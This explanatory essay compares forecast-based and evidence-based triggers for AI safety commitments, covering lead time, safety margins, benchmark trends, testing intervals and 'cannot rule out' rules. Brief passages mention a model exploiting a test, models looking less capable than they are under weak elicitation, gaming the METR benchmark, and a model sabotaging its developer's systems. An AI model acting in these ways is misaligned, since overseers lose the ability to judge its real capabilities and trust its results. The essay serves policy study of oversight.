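# Forecast-based and evidence-based triggers for AI safety commitments: lead time versus manipulability

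## What AI triggers are and the two kinds of signal they read

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule, fixed in advance, to take a stated action if a stated condition holds. In AI safety, the action usually requires a sacrifice, such as a developer holding back a new model or stopping its training. The condition, or *trigger*, is a sign that the model is dangerous or soon will be. Companies have written such commitments into their policies since late 2023, and researchers have proposed them for laws and treaties. The trigger can be a forecast, which may come early but which people with a stake in the outcome can skew. It can also be a test result or an incident, which is harder to dispute but may arrive too late.

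### One commitment and its parts

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through one commitment in detail, for a hypothetical AI model that could replace a human expert as an adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise and fewer would want to misuse it, so a model that offered it to any user would greatly increase the number of people able to build such a weapon. The commitment is roughly that a developer may deploy such a model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't meet both requirements shouldn't deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can.

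A trigger needs a *signal* to set it off. The ideal signal of whether a model helps novices build a chemical or biological weapon would come from an experiment that nobody is going to run. Determined novices would get the model and some basic equipment, try to make and release a weapon, and be compared with a control group that lacks the model. Karnofsky suggested more practical substitutes. Novices could attempt a similarly difficult laboratory task with a harmless organism. An even more practical option, and the most common when he wrote, is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology. This is a *precursor test*, which measures an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one.

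The trigger also needs a *threshold*. Karnofsky's is a "substantial chance" of success, for instance above 10 percent, for a malicious person who has a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months. Finally, the trigger needs a *judge* to decide whether the signal has passed the threshold. In a voluntary policy the judge is normally the company, though Karnofsky hoped that outside auditors and regulators would take over part of the job.

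A trigger is paired with an *action* (here the two safeguards, or a pause until they exist) and a *condition for release*, which settles when the action ends. People tend to forget the release condition, but *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) includes one. In its scheme, a developer whose model fails a set of danger tests pauses the related work, other developers hear of it and pause too, and work resumes only on stated safety conditions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the same question for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model, where release means raising the cap once some agreed condition holds. Without a release condition, signatories accept a stop of unknown length, which gives them a reason to resist ever letting the trigger fire.

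No test measures the dangerous ability exactly, so the trigger should fire somewhat before the ability is clearly present. The *safety margin*, which Karnofsky calls a buffer, is the gap between the capability level at which the trigger fires and the level thought dangerous.

### The same commitment with each kind of signal

An *evidence trigger* fires on something already observed, such as a test result, a measured quantity or an incident. Karnofsky's example in that form might read:

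> If more than 10 percent of novices using the model complete a harmless laboratory task as hard as making the weapon, the safeguards must be in place before anyone deploys the model.

A *forecast trigger* fires when a stated probability of a future event passes a threshold:

> If a named panel estimates at least a 20 percent chance that some model will pass that same study within twelve months, the safeguards must be in place before anyone deploys a new model.

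The numbers are only illustrative. A trigger that includes a percentage is not necessarily a forecast trigger. The 10 percent describes what an existing model can do, which a study can measure, whereas the 20 percent is about a model that may not exist yet. A *hybrid trigger* uses both signals, together or in sequence.

The forecast version gives more *lead time*, the time between the trigger firing and the danger it is meant to prevent. If the panel is right, it gives up to a year. The evidence version cannot fire until a capable model exists and someone has recruited the novices and waited for them to finish their work. During that time, the model's weights are protected only by whatever security the developer already had.

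The drawback of the forecast version is *false alarms*, firings when no danger was coming. Suppose the panel is perfectly calibrated, so that things it calls 20 percent likely happen one time in five. Then on four out of five occasions when its estimate just reaches a 20 percent threshold, no model passes the study that year, even though the panel made no mistake. Firing may still be right, because safeguards that cost C and reliably avert damage D pay for themselves once the chance of that damage exceeds C/D. For $5 billion of safeguards against a $100 billion catastrophe, that is 5 percent. But developers who have paid for safeguards after four false alarms will not be patient about a fifth alarm. The opposite error is a *miss*, a failure to fire when danger was coming. The evidence version can miss when the study is too easy to fail or comes too late.

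*Manipulability* is how easily someone can make a trigger fire, or keep it from firing, against the facts. A panellist who privately believes the probability is 25 percent can say 15, and no observation available that day will contradict her. To keep an evidence-based trigger from firing, someone has to interfere with the study or with the model's performance in it. That may often be harder, but it doesn't require falsifying a result, since a half-hearted effort to get the best out of the model would be enough.

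The two kinds of trigger can give different results for the same threshold. Google DeepMind's safety framework lists "critical capability levels", two of which concern AI that automates or greatly speeds up machine-learning research. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, notes that the published documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model marks both as not reached. It estimates about a 31 percent chance that Google will report crossing its alert threshold for such research before the end of 2027. So as of October 2026, an evidence trigger set at that threshold has not fired, but a forecast trigger set at 25 percent would have. Whoever decides what Google reports can influence both signals, however, because the forecast is about a reported crossing.

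Either kind of trigger has to be concrete enough for a judge to apply. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about red lines, meaning fixed thresholds that set off a large response. One former researcher at a leading laboratory called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another participant pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger that originally worried people.

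### Where the idea came from

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on what they called responsible scaling policies, and the first companies published such policies late that year. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues urged governments to adopt policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. They also asked the major companies to set out "if-then" commitments to bridge the time until regulation was ready. They warned that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, so any decision that relies on a model not having crossed a line needs a large safety margin.

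Karnofsky's paper of September 2024 turned the phrase into a framework. Part of its appeal was political. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them never can sign the same commitment, the first expecting it to bite and the second expecting to pay for little beyond some testing. His second paper, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, took up the question of where to put the thresholds. A *tripwire capability* is an ability that would call for strong and possibly costly safeguards. He looked for abilities with a plausible route to harm, where the safeguards are hard to build (if they are cheap, just build them now) and where the damage without them could exceed $100 billion, or be substantially likely to exceed $10 billion. His six candidates were:

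- advising a nonexpert on a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state build far more damaging ones
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations
- speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research itself

He paired each tripwire with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, on the reasoning that once a model passes those there is no practical way left to show that it is safe. Another of his criteria was that the ability might emerge relatively soon. That is a forecast, and Karnofsky calls the exercise "fraught". So even a trigger that fires purely on evidence depends on somebody's earlier prediction about which abilities were worth testing for. (Karnofsky discloses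 that he is married to the president of Anthropic, and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

Companies meanwhile wrote their own versions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and in 2025, 12 companies published or updated one. The frameworks differ in what happens at the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 version required safeguards at a level called High and a halt to further development at Critical until stronger safeguards were ready. Google DeepMind's used "early warning" tests with alert thresholds that build in a safety margin.

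Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which public bodies, rather than companies, would judge whether a model is too dangerous. Member states, which would have to include the United States and China, would agree on a level of training computation above which every model is audited during development. Government AI safety institutes, or similar public bodies, would test these models with access to their inner workings. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that its development paused. The computation level determines which models are audited, but the trigger is the institutes' finding. This is mostly an evidence-based trigger, though the institutes could also demand a "safety case", a structured argument that risk stays below a stated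 number. Scholefield and colleagues compare this with the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one core-damage accident per reactor in 10,000 years. AI has no comparable operating record, so a number of this kind would be a forecast.

In late 2026 such commitments remain mostly voluntary, and Anthropic has rewritten its own, dropping an earlier pledge to pause. The newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessment and a board committee (Center for AI Safety, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment writes in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security Newswire) that the accord does not legally require any of the companies to change anything.

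### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" that helps explain why policymakers might set conditions rather than regulate now or wait. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may impose measures that turn out useless or even harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed.

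If-then commitments are supposed to get around this. The parties agree on a response now, while nobody knows whether it will be necessary, and carry it out only if the condition holds. A writer for Transformer, a publication on AI policy, recommended such commitments for that reason, as a form of "evidence-based" policy under which no restriction applies until there is evidence for it.

This helps with the delay in passing laws, which can take years, but the dilemma remains because someone still has to decide how much evidence the trigger should require. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, objected early on that the company policies presume a model safe until proven otherwise, and that waiting for the danger to show itself defeats the purpose when the risk is extinction. Lowering the threshold or adding a forecast would make the trigger act sooner, but some of the researchers interviewed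 about red lines worried that setting them too early would hamper useful work. Whether it is worse to trigger too early or too late depends on the harm. A late trigger is a nuisance if the harm is reversible, but it is close to worthless for a pandemic.

### Who wants the trigger to fire

An *interested party* is anyone who gains or loses from the triggered action itself, apart from any reward for accuracy. The developer is the obvious example, since it loses sales and time if the trigger fires. Miotti and Wasil complained that under the voluntary policies the company decides how much risk is acceptable and may abandon the policy if it worries about competitors. Karnofsky defended roughly that kind of escape clause for cases where someone outside the commitment is close to building a more capable model. The clause is in effect a second trigger that switches off the first, and in a voluntary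 policy the developer again decides whether it has been met. The choice of signal can also serve an interest. The same Transformer writer suspected that people who call for evidence-based rules but decline to name any evidence that would satisfy them may just want to forestall regulation.

Other people would like the trigger to fire. A developer gains when a rival has to pause and it does not. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis from 2026, warns that a pact among laboratories to slow down can legally resemble an agreement among competitors to restrict output, and the Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit already accuses four laboratories of making such an agreement. Campaigners for regulation also have a stake. Team Human, a movement that more than 60 well-known online creators launched on 3 October 2026, demands an international agreement to slow AI down,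 and would get part of what it wants if the trigger fired. This doesn't imply that anyone involved is dishonest, but a design that guards only against developers playing danger down leaves out the risk that others will exaggerate it.

Forecast triggers have so far been proposed but not adopted. A limited search in October 2026 found no government or company that had tied a binding action to a pooled forecast. The forecasts themselves are plentiful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that a government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2028, and a 75 percent chance by 2034. On 12 June 2026, shortly after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count under the institute's rules, because the question concerned release and the models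 were already out. Any law tied to a forecast will face similar disputes over what counts. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported a price from Polymarket, a betting site, and advised investors in chips and data centres to watch it. Those investors stand to lose money from a pause, and some of them can trade in the market that is supposed to predict it. The closest to a worked-out forecast trigger is the proposal in the economist Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026).

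## How much warning a trigger must give

Any trigger is useful only if it fires early enough for someone to respond, and the warning needed depends on the response. A developer can withdraw a model from sale almost at once, but protecting the model's weights from a foreign intelligence service takes much longer.

### The timing condition

A trigger gives enough warning if

> lead time ≥ time to test + time to decide + time to put the safeguard in place

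The clock starts when a model crosses the threshold, whether or not anyone has noticed. (For a forecast trigger, polling the forecasters takes the place of the test.)

Even routine testing takes METR at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of how models do on more than a hundred software tasks. The roughly 1,000 runs in one evaluation should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated. Harder questions take longer. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic working out how fast its AI development was moving and how much its own models contributed, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

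Those durations apply only if a suitable test already exists. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) reported that when METR, where he directs policy, wrote research tasks meant to take a skilled person eight hours, models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. He warned that a team can spend months building a test that soon becomes too easy for models.

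The decision can be quick if few people make it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version effective that May, aimed for "about a month" for testing and decision together. The chief executive and a designated officer made the decision, then told the board and an oversight trust before deployment. A treaty body whose members have to consult their governments would probably take longer.

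Putting the safeguard in place is the longest and least certain part of the lead time. Painter said that many companies had modelled their security tiers on a report about protecting model weights by RAND, an American research institute. RAND's third level is meant to keep out hacking groups that no state supports, and the levels above it are meant to deter states. Painter gave no timetable for reaching those higher levels. He said people still debate whether a developer can keep out a determined state, or for how long. If it can't, no trigger is early enough for that safeguard, and the only remaining option is not to have weights that a state would want to steal.

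Even reaching the lower security levels takes a lot of staff time. One person told Painter that a company of 30 people might have to take everyone off research to reach the required security. Anthropic expected its middle tier, which did not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

A developer can shorten the time it needs to build a safeguard by using a cruder measure instead. Anthropic's policy allowed interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network or blocking certain answers, provided they gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, the company would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if security was the problem. A commitment to stop therefore needs much less warning than a commitment to build, although stopping does nothing about a copy that someone has already stolen. A developer can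 also save time by starting to build before the trigger fires, but it may then pay for a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary.

### What a safety margin buys

The safety margin is a distance in capability, so turning it into time requires a speed. AI progress on many measures is roughly exponential, which makes the natural unit of speed the *doubling time*:

> lead time = number of doublings in the margin × doubling time

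The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the dangerous level divided by the trigger level.

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure to which this applies. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length indicates the task's difficulty, and the model itself usually works several times faster. Suppose a trigger fires when models reach 4-hour tasks and the danger begins at 16-hour tasks, a margin of two doublings. The 16-hour threshold is invented for this example, since nobody has shown that anything in particular becomes possible at that level.

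The speed depends on which period one measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, after enlarging the set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. At these rates, the same two doublings would give about 14, 6 or 8 months of warning, respectively.

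The measurements have also become less precise at the task lengths the example uses. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task set has few very long tasks, and that the human completion time for many of those is a guess. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the example, a model at the bottom of that range has only just passed the trigger, while one at the top is two doublings past the danger level.

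Choices in the analysis also affect how much warning a trigger gives. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent drop is about a third of a doubling, or nearly six weeks of warning if horizons double every four months.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and observe that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where success takes judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

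The formula also assumes that the next doubling will be as hard as the last one and take as long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption about difficulty by re-analysing 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above that range, difficulty grows fairly steadily with each doubling, which supports the difficulty assumption in the 4-to-16-hour example. A margin within the 2-to-30-minute range would give far less warning than the formula suggests.

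The second part of the assumption fails if AI speeds up its own development. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR's best guess was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence, so outsiders cannot check much of this. If progress became twice as fast halfway through the margin, the first doubling would take seven months and the second three and a half, so the margin would last ten and a half months instead of fourteen.

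A model's time horizon in one field is also a poor predictor of its horizon in another. METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than for software. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months. A margin measured in hours of programming is therefore very weak evidence of when a model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

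### What the gap between tests costs

So far the calculation assumes that testing begins the moment a model crosses the threshold. But if a model crosses it the day after a test, nobody finds out until the next one, so the longest possible gap between tests also has to be subtracted from the lead time.

Anthropic's 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten, required a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. This meant either a fourfold rise in *effective compute* (a performance gain equal to what four times the training computation would have brought) or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's capabilities. Anthropic used calendar time for the second threshold because it could not measure those improvements directly. The designated officer could also order an assessment sooner.

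A large new model would normally meet the compute condition early. Gradual improvement through better prompting, tools and fine-tuning is the bad case, because it could go six months without a full assessment. The table shows how much of a two-doubling margin remains for building the safeguard after those six months and one more for the test and the decision.

| Doubling time | Total warning | Left if tests are six months apart | Left if tests are one month apart |
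|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| 89 days | about 6 months | none (a month late) | about 4 months |

If the safeguard takes six months to build (again an invented figure), half-yearly testing is frequent enough only at the slowest pace. Monthly testing is barely enough at the middle pace. At the fastest pace neither is enough, so the trigger has to be lower or the developer has to start building before it fires.

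Anthropic tried to allow for the gap by requiring its testers to leave headroom in case someone stole a model, or fine-tuned it through Anthropic's own products, in the months after the test. The testers also made informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next full round, so this evidence-based trigger included some forecasting. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that safeguards might therefore be in force for a substantial period before any model was demonstrably close to the threshold.

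Testing more often would help, but it takes up the time of a few specialists. In the summer of 2026, METR's tracker still lacked results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity. The tracker covers public models, but according to Rodriguez, Anthropic had three internal models that outperformed anything on the market. A judge who waits for a model's public release therefore starts late, even if testing is prompt.

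Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore propose matching the audit schedule to how quickly things change. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture periodically and conduct a new review after a new release or a serious incident, while software would continuously monitor whatever changes quickly.

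### Measurements that point ahead

An evidence trigger can also gain time by measuring something that tends to come before the danger. Training computation is the earliest such measurement. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. The developer knows the size of its cluster and the length of the planned run, so it can tell, before there is a finished model to test, that the model will cross the threshold.

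Training compute is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers. In METR's study of Anthropic, the researchers ruled out additional computing power as the explanation for the faster progress, so a compute threshold would not have detected it. Avoiding the threshold is also fairly simple. A developer can stop a run just short of it and spend the rest of its budget on later refinement, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. Counting effective compute would catch some of this, but somebody has to measure it on a model in training, which loses part of the advance warning. Compute thresholds are therefore more useful for deciding which developers to test than which to stop, and the treaty proposal by Scholefield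 and colleagues uses them to decide whom to test.

Precursor tests come later than a compute threshold and are closer to the danger. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, for instance, are set below its critical capability levels to leave time for a response. The time this leaves depends on how soon the dangerous ability follows the easier one being tested, and there is little data on that.

Anthropic's policy offers one rough case. Its precursor for automated AI research was the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By the time models reached that point, the company aimed to have its middle tier of security in place or nearly so, and it would begin testing for the full ability. In December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker at about five hours, which is within the range, though only at a 50 percent success rate. Anthropic's later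 threshold for dangerous acceleration is the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and METR's best guess puts the company at or near that pace by October 2026. On this reading, the precursor came about ten months ahead. That estimate rests on redacted evidence and has a wide margin of error, but ten months is not long for a company that still has to strengthen its security.

Precursor tests can mislead because AI abilities are uneven. A model may pass the easier test long before it is dangerous, or acquire the dangerous ability without the precursor. A test also stops being useful once every new model passes it. Painter suggested that conditions might then have to use other evidence, such as how heavily a company's own researchers rely on AI. A developer can also keep a trigger from firing by testing half-heartedly. Anthropic's policy tried to prevent this by requiring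 tests on versions without safety training, because that training might make a model refuse the task and look incapable.

The most flexible option is to extrapolate a benchmark trend. A rule might require safeguards once the fitted line predicts 16-hour tasks within a year. Unlike a panel's forecast, this doesn't depend on anyone's judgment when the rule is applied, and the drafters can make the lead time as long as they like. However, they must decide in advance which years of data to include. As the doubling times above show, that choice alone can cut the warning time by more than half.

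Cotra's experience shows how far off the trend line can be. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached an estimated 12 hours two and a half months after its predecessor's release. At a seven-month doubling time, that rise should have taken almost nine months. If the 12-hour estimate is right, a trigger tied to the long-run trend would have given about six months less warning than expected. Cotra doesn't take the estimate at face value because it is so noisy, but she still concluded that her forecasts had been too conservative.

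Critics see the opposite error. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, and that forecasts built on them increasingly overstate performance on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him on the present level of performance. In October, by the company's own estimates, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. A trigger set at "half of all 4-hour tasks" would have fired on METR's benchmark in late 2025, but would still not have fired on OpenAI's everyday work almost a year later.

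The same figures are less reassuring about speed, since both success rates at least doubled in seven months, from 23 and 13 percent in March. Naam also largely leaves Anthropic, where METR reports the sharp acceleration, out of his comparison because it has published less detail. Performance on real work is probably a better guide to danger than a benchmark, but developers own the data and decide what to release.

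A benchmark trend can also bend without anyone falsifying a score. A forum post, *how to game the metr plot*, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025, and that their topics were public. A laboratory that trained heavily on similar problems could move the curve, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that six years of earlier data and similar trends on other benchmarks make the general exponential pattern hard to dismiss. That defends the long-run trend better than it defends a trigger, which fires on the latest few points. (How to score runs in which a model exploits the test is a separate dispute.)

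### When a warning is worth acting on

Longer warning usually means weaker evidence, so somebody has to decide how much certainty to demand. The break-even rule for safeguards in the previous section is a version of weather forecasting's *cost-loss rule*. A fruit grower, for instance, should spend $2,000 on heating an orchard to save $20,000 of fruit once the chance of frost exceeds 10 percent. In general:

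> act when p > C/L

where p is the probability of the harm, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would avoid.

For AI, a late trigger makes acting harder to justify because a safeguard that isn't ready in time prevents less of the loss. Suppose that holding back a model and securing it costs $4 billion, and that the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the benchmark Karnofsky used when choosing tripwires. If the trigger is early enough for the safeguard to remove 80 percent of the risk, the loss avoided is $80 billion, and acting is justified when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 5 percent. If the trigger is so late that the half-finished safeguard removes only 40 percent of the risk, the loss avoided falls to $40 billion and the threshold rises to 10 percent.

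The rule's assumptions fit orchards better than AI. It needs a calibrated probability, and forecasters can check their record on frost every winter. It assumes the choice is now or never, but a developer could wait for the next test or take a cheap first step before an expensive second one. It also measures the loss in money and treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a certain small one. Few people reason that way about extinction, for which there is no agreed value of L.

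The rule assumes that whoever pays for the action would also bear the loss, and this assumption causes the most trouble here. It holds for the grower, who owns both the heaters and the fruit. A developer pays the whole $4 billion, but if it went bankrupt after a catastrophe, it might bear only $10 billion of the damage. A safeguard that removes 80 percent of the risk then saves the developer $8 billion, so its threshold for acting is a 50 percent probability of catastrophe, while society's is 5 percent. Between those two probabilities, the developer and the public can both apply the rule correctly and still disagree about whether the trigger should fire.

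## Why triggers based on test results and incidents can fire too late

A trigger that depends on a test fires only after the developer has trained a model, tested it, interpreted the results and decided that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer then has to put the safeguard in place. The timing condition in the previous section allows for these steps, but it assumes that the test gives an answer. Often it doesn't, and then the delay has no obvious limit. A trigger that depends on an incident can't fire until somebody notices the incident and reports it.

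### From a trained model to a safeguard

Frequent testing is hard to do well. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required a round of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that it finished one round three days late because its teams were still working on how to get the best performance out of the model. Some tests also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. The policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but in one domain the company had not designed its tests to establish that margin and had no method that could predict it with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and judged the risk minimal.

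Version 2, in October 2024, lengthened the interval from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Version 2 also dropped the requirement to use tests fixed in advance, because Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic would instead use the best evidence available at the time to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. The reason for this change is sensible, but the change shifts work from running tests to interpreting them, which takes a less predictable amount of time.

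### Models in use before release

A safeguard is on time if it is in place before the model can do harm, and when that is depends on the danger. A novice who wants help with a weapon can't use the model until the developer releases it or someone steals it. But a model can sabotage its developer's systems, or greatly speed up research on its successors, as soon as employees start using it. A trigger that only blocks public release is too late for those two dangers, however promptly the developer tests.

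This gap mattered a good deal in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's three internal models finished training in July (Model 2), August to September (Model 3) and September to October (Model 4). It attributes the acceleration that METR found to these models, so someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could have missed it. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would support the view that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace. That view is no longer tenable once the internal models are included.

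Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does cover internal models, but the timetable depends on the company's own judgment. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it may determine that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish an analysis. Those 30 days run from the determination rather than from the first day of use, and employees may already have been working with the model for some time. (There is also a review before internal deployment, to which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a section.)

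On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That is about as long as METR needs for a routine evaluation, but much less than the 11 weeks it needed to study the acceleration. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay behind the announcement, outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Scripps News reports that Amodei wants the assessments to cover models used only inside the major laboratories.

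### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic announced version 3 of its policy in February 2026, it said its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. It called this the "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. But passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, either.

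Quick tests lose their value as models improve because they measure something that a dangerous model needs but that a harmless one may also have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous and that a dangerous model passes a biology quiz 99 percent of the time. If harmless models pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability of danger from 10 to 52 percent and a fail lowers it to about 0.1 percent, so either result is informative. If models improve and harmless ones pass 90 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability only from 10 to 11 percent. A fail would still be informative, but few models would fail.

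To get a better test, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which studied real laboratory work rather than answers to questions. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies finish. If a trial lasts six months and time horizons double every four months, the newest models at the end can handle software tasks 2.8 times as long as the tested model can. Nobody knows how that increase translates into laboratory help, which is part of the ambiguity.

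A slow trial can still be useful after newer models have come out. If the older model gave novices substantial help, newer ones very probably would too, so a clearly positive result can still fire the trigger. A clearly negative result, however, can't show that a newer model is safe. Quick tests used to be good at ruling out danger, but for biology they no longer are, which leaves developers without a timely way to show that a new model is safe.

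### The "cannot rule out" rule

One response is to reverse the burden of proof, as Anthropic's 2025 policy does with a "cannot rule out" rule that applies the safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. An ordinary evidence trigger fires when the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is high, say above 90 percent, whereas a "cannot rule out" trigger fires unless that probability is low, say below 5 percent. When the probability is between those levels, only the "cannot rule out" trigger fires.

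Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter tier of safeguards against theft and misuse for weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

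Acting before there is proof can add considerable lead time. Nine months after activating the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous. A trigger that required proof would presumably not have fired in that time, and the company would have been selling increasingly capable models without those safeguards.

A "cannot rule out" rule causes more false alarms. If ten models in the zone of ambiguity each have a 20 percent chance of being over the threshold, on average two of them are over it. The rule would apply the safeguard to all ten, eight of them unnecessarily, while a rule that requires proof would apply it to none and miss the two that need it. Whether applying it to all ten is worthwhile depends on the cost of the safeguard, as in the cost-loss rule. For ASL-3 it probably was, since Anthropic reports that it could implement those safeguards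 alone and at reasonable cost. If the safeguard means halting development, applying it unnecessarily in eight cases out of ten would be very hard to defend to investors or staff.

The rule also makes it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence it could take to governments and other companies, but a developer that acts because it can't exclude a danger has no such evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. One company can take such a precaution on its own, but the precaution is a poor basis for a rule that binds competitors, who could reasonably draw a different conclusion from the same results.

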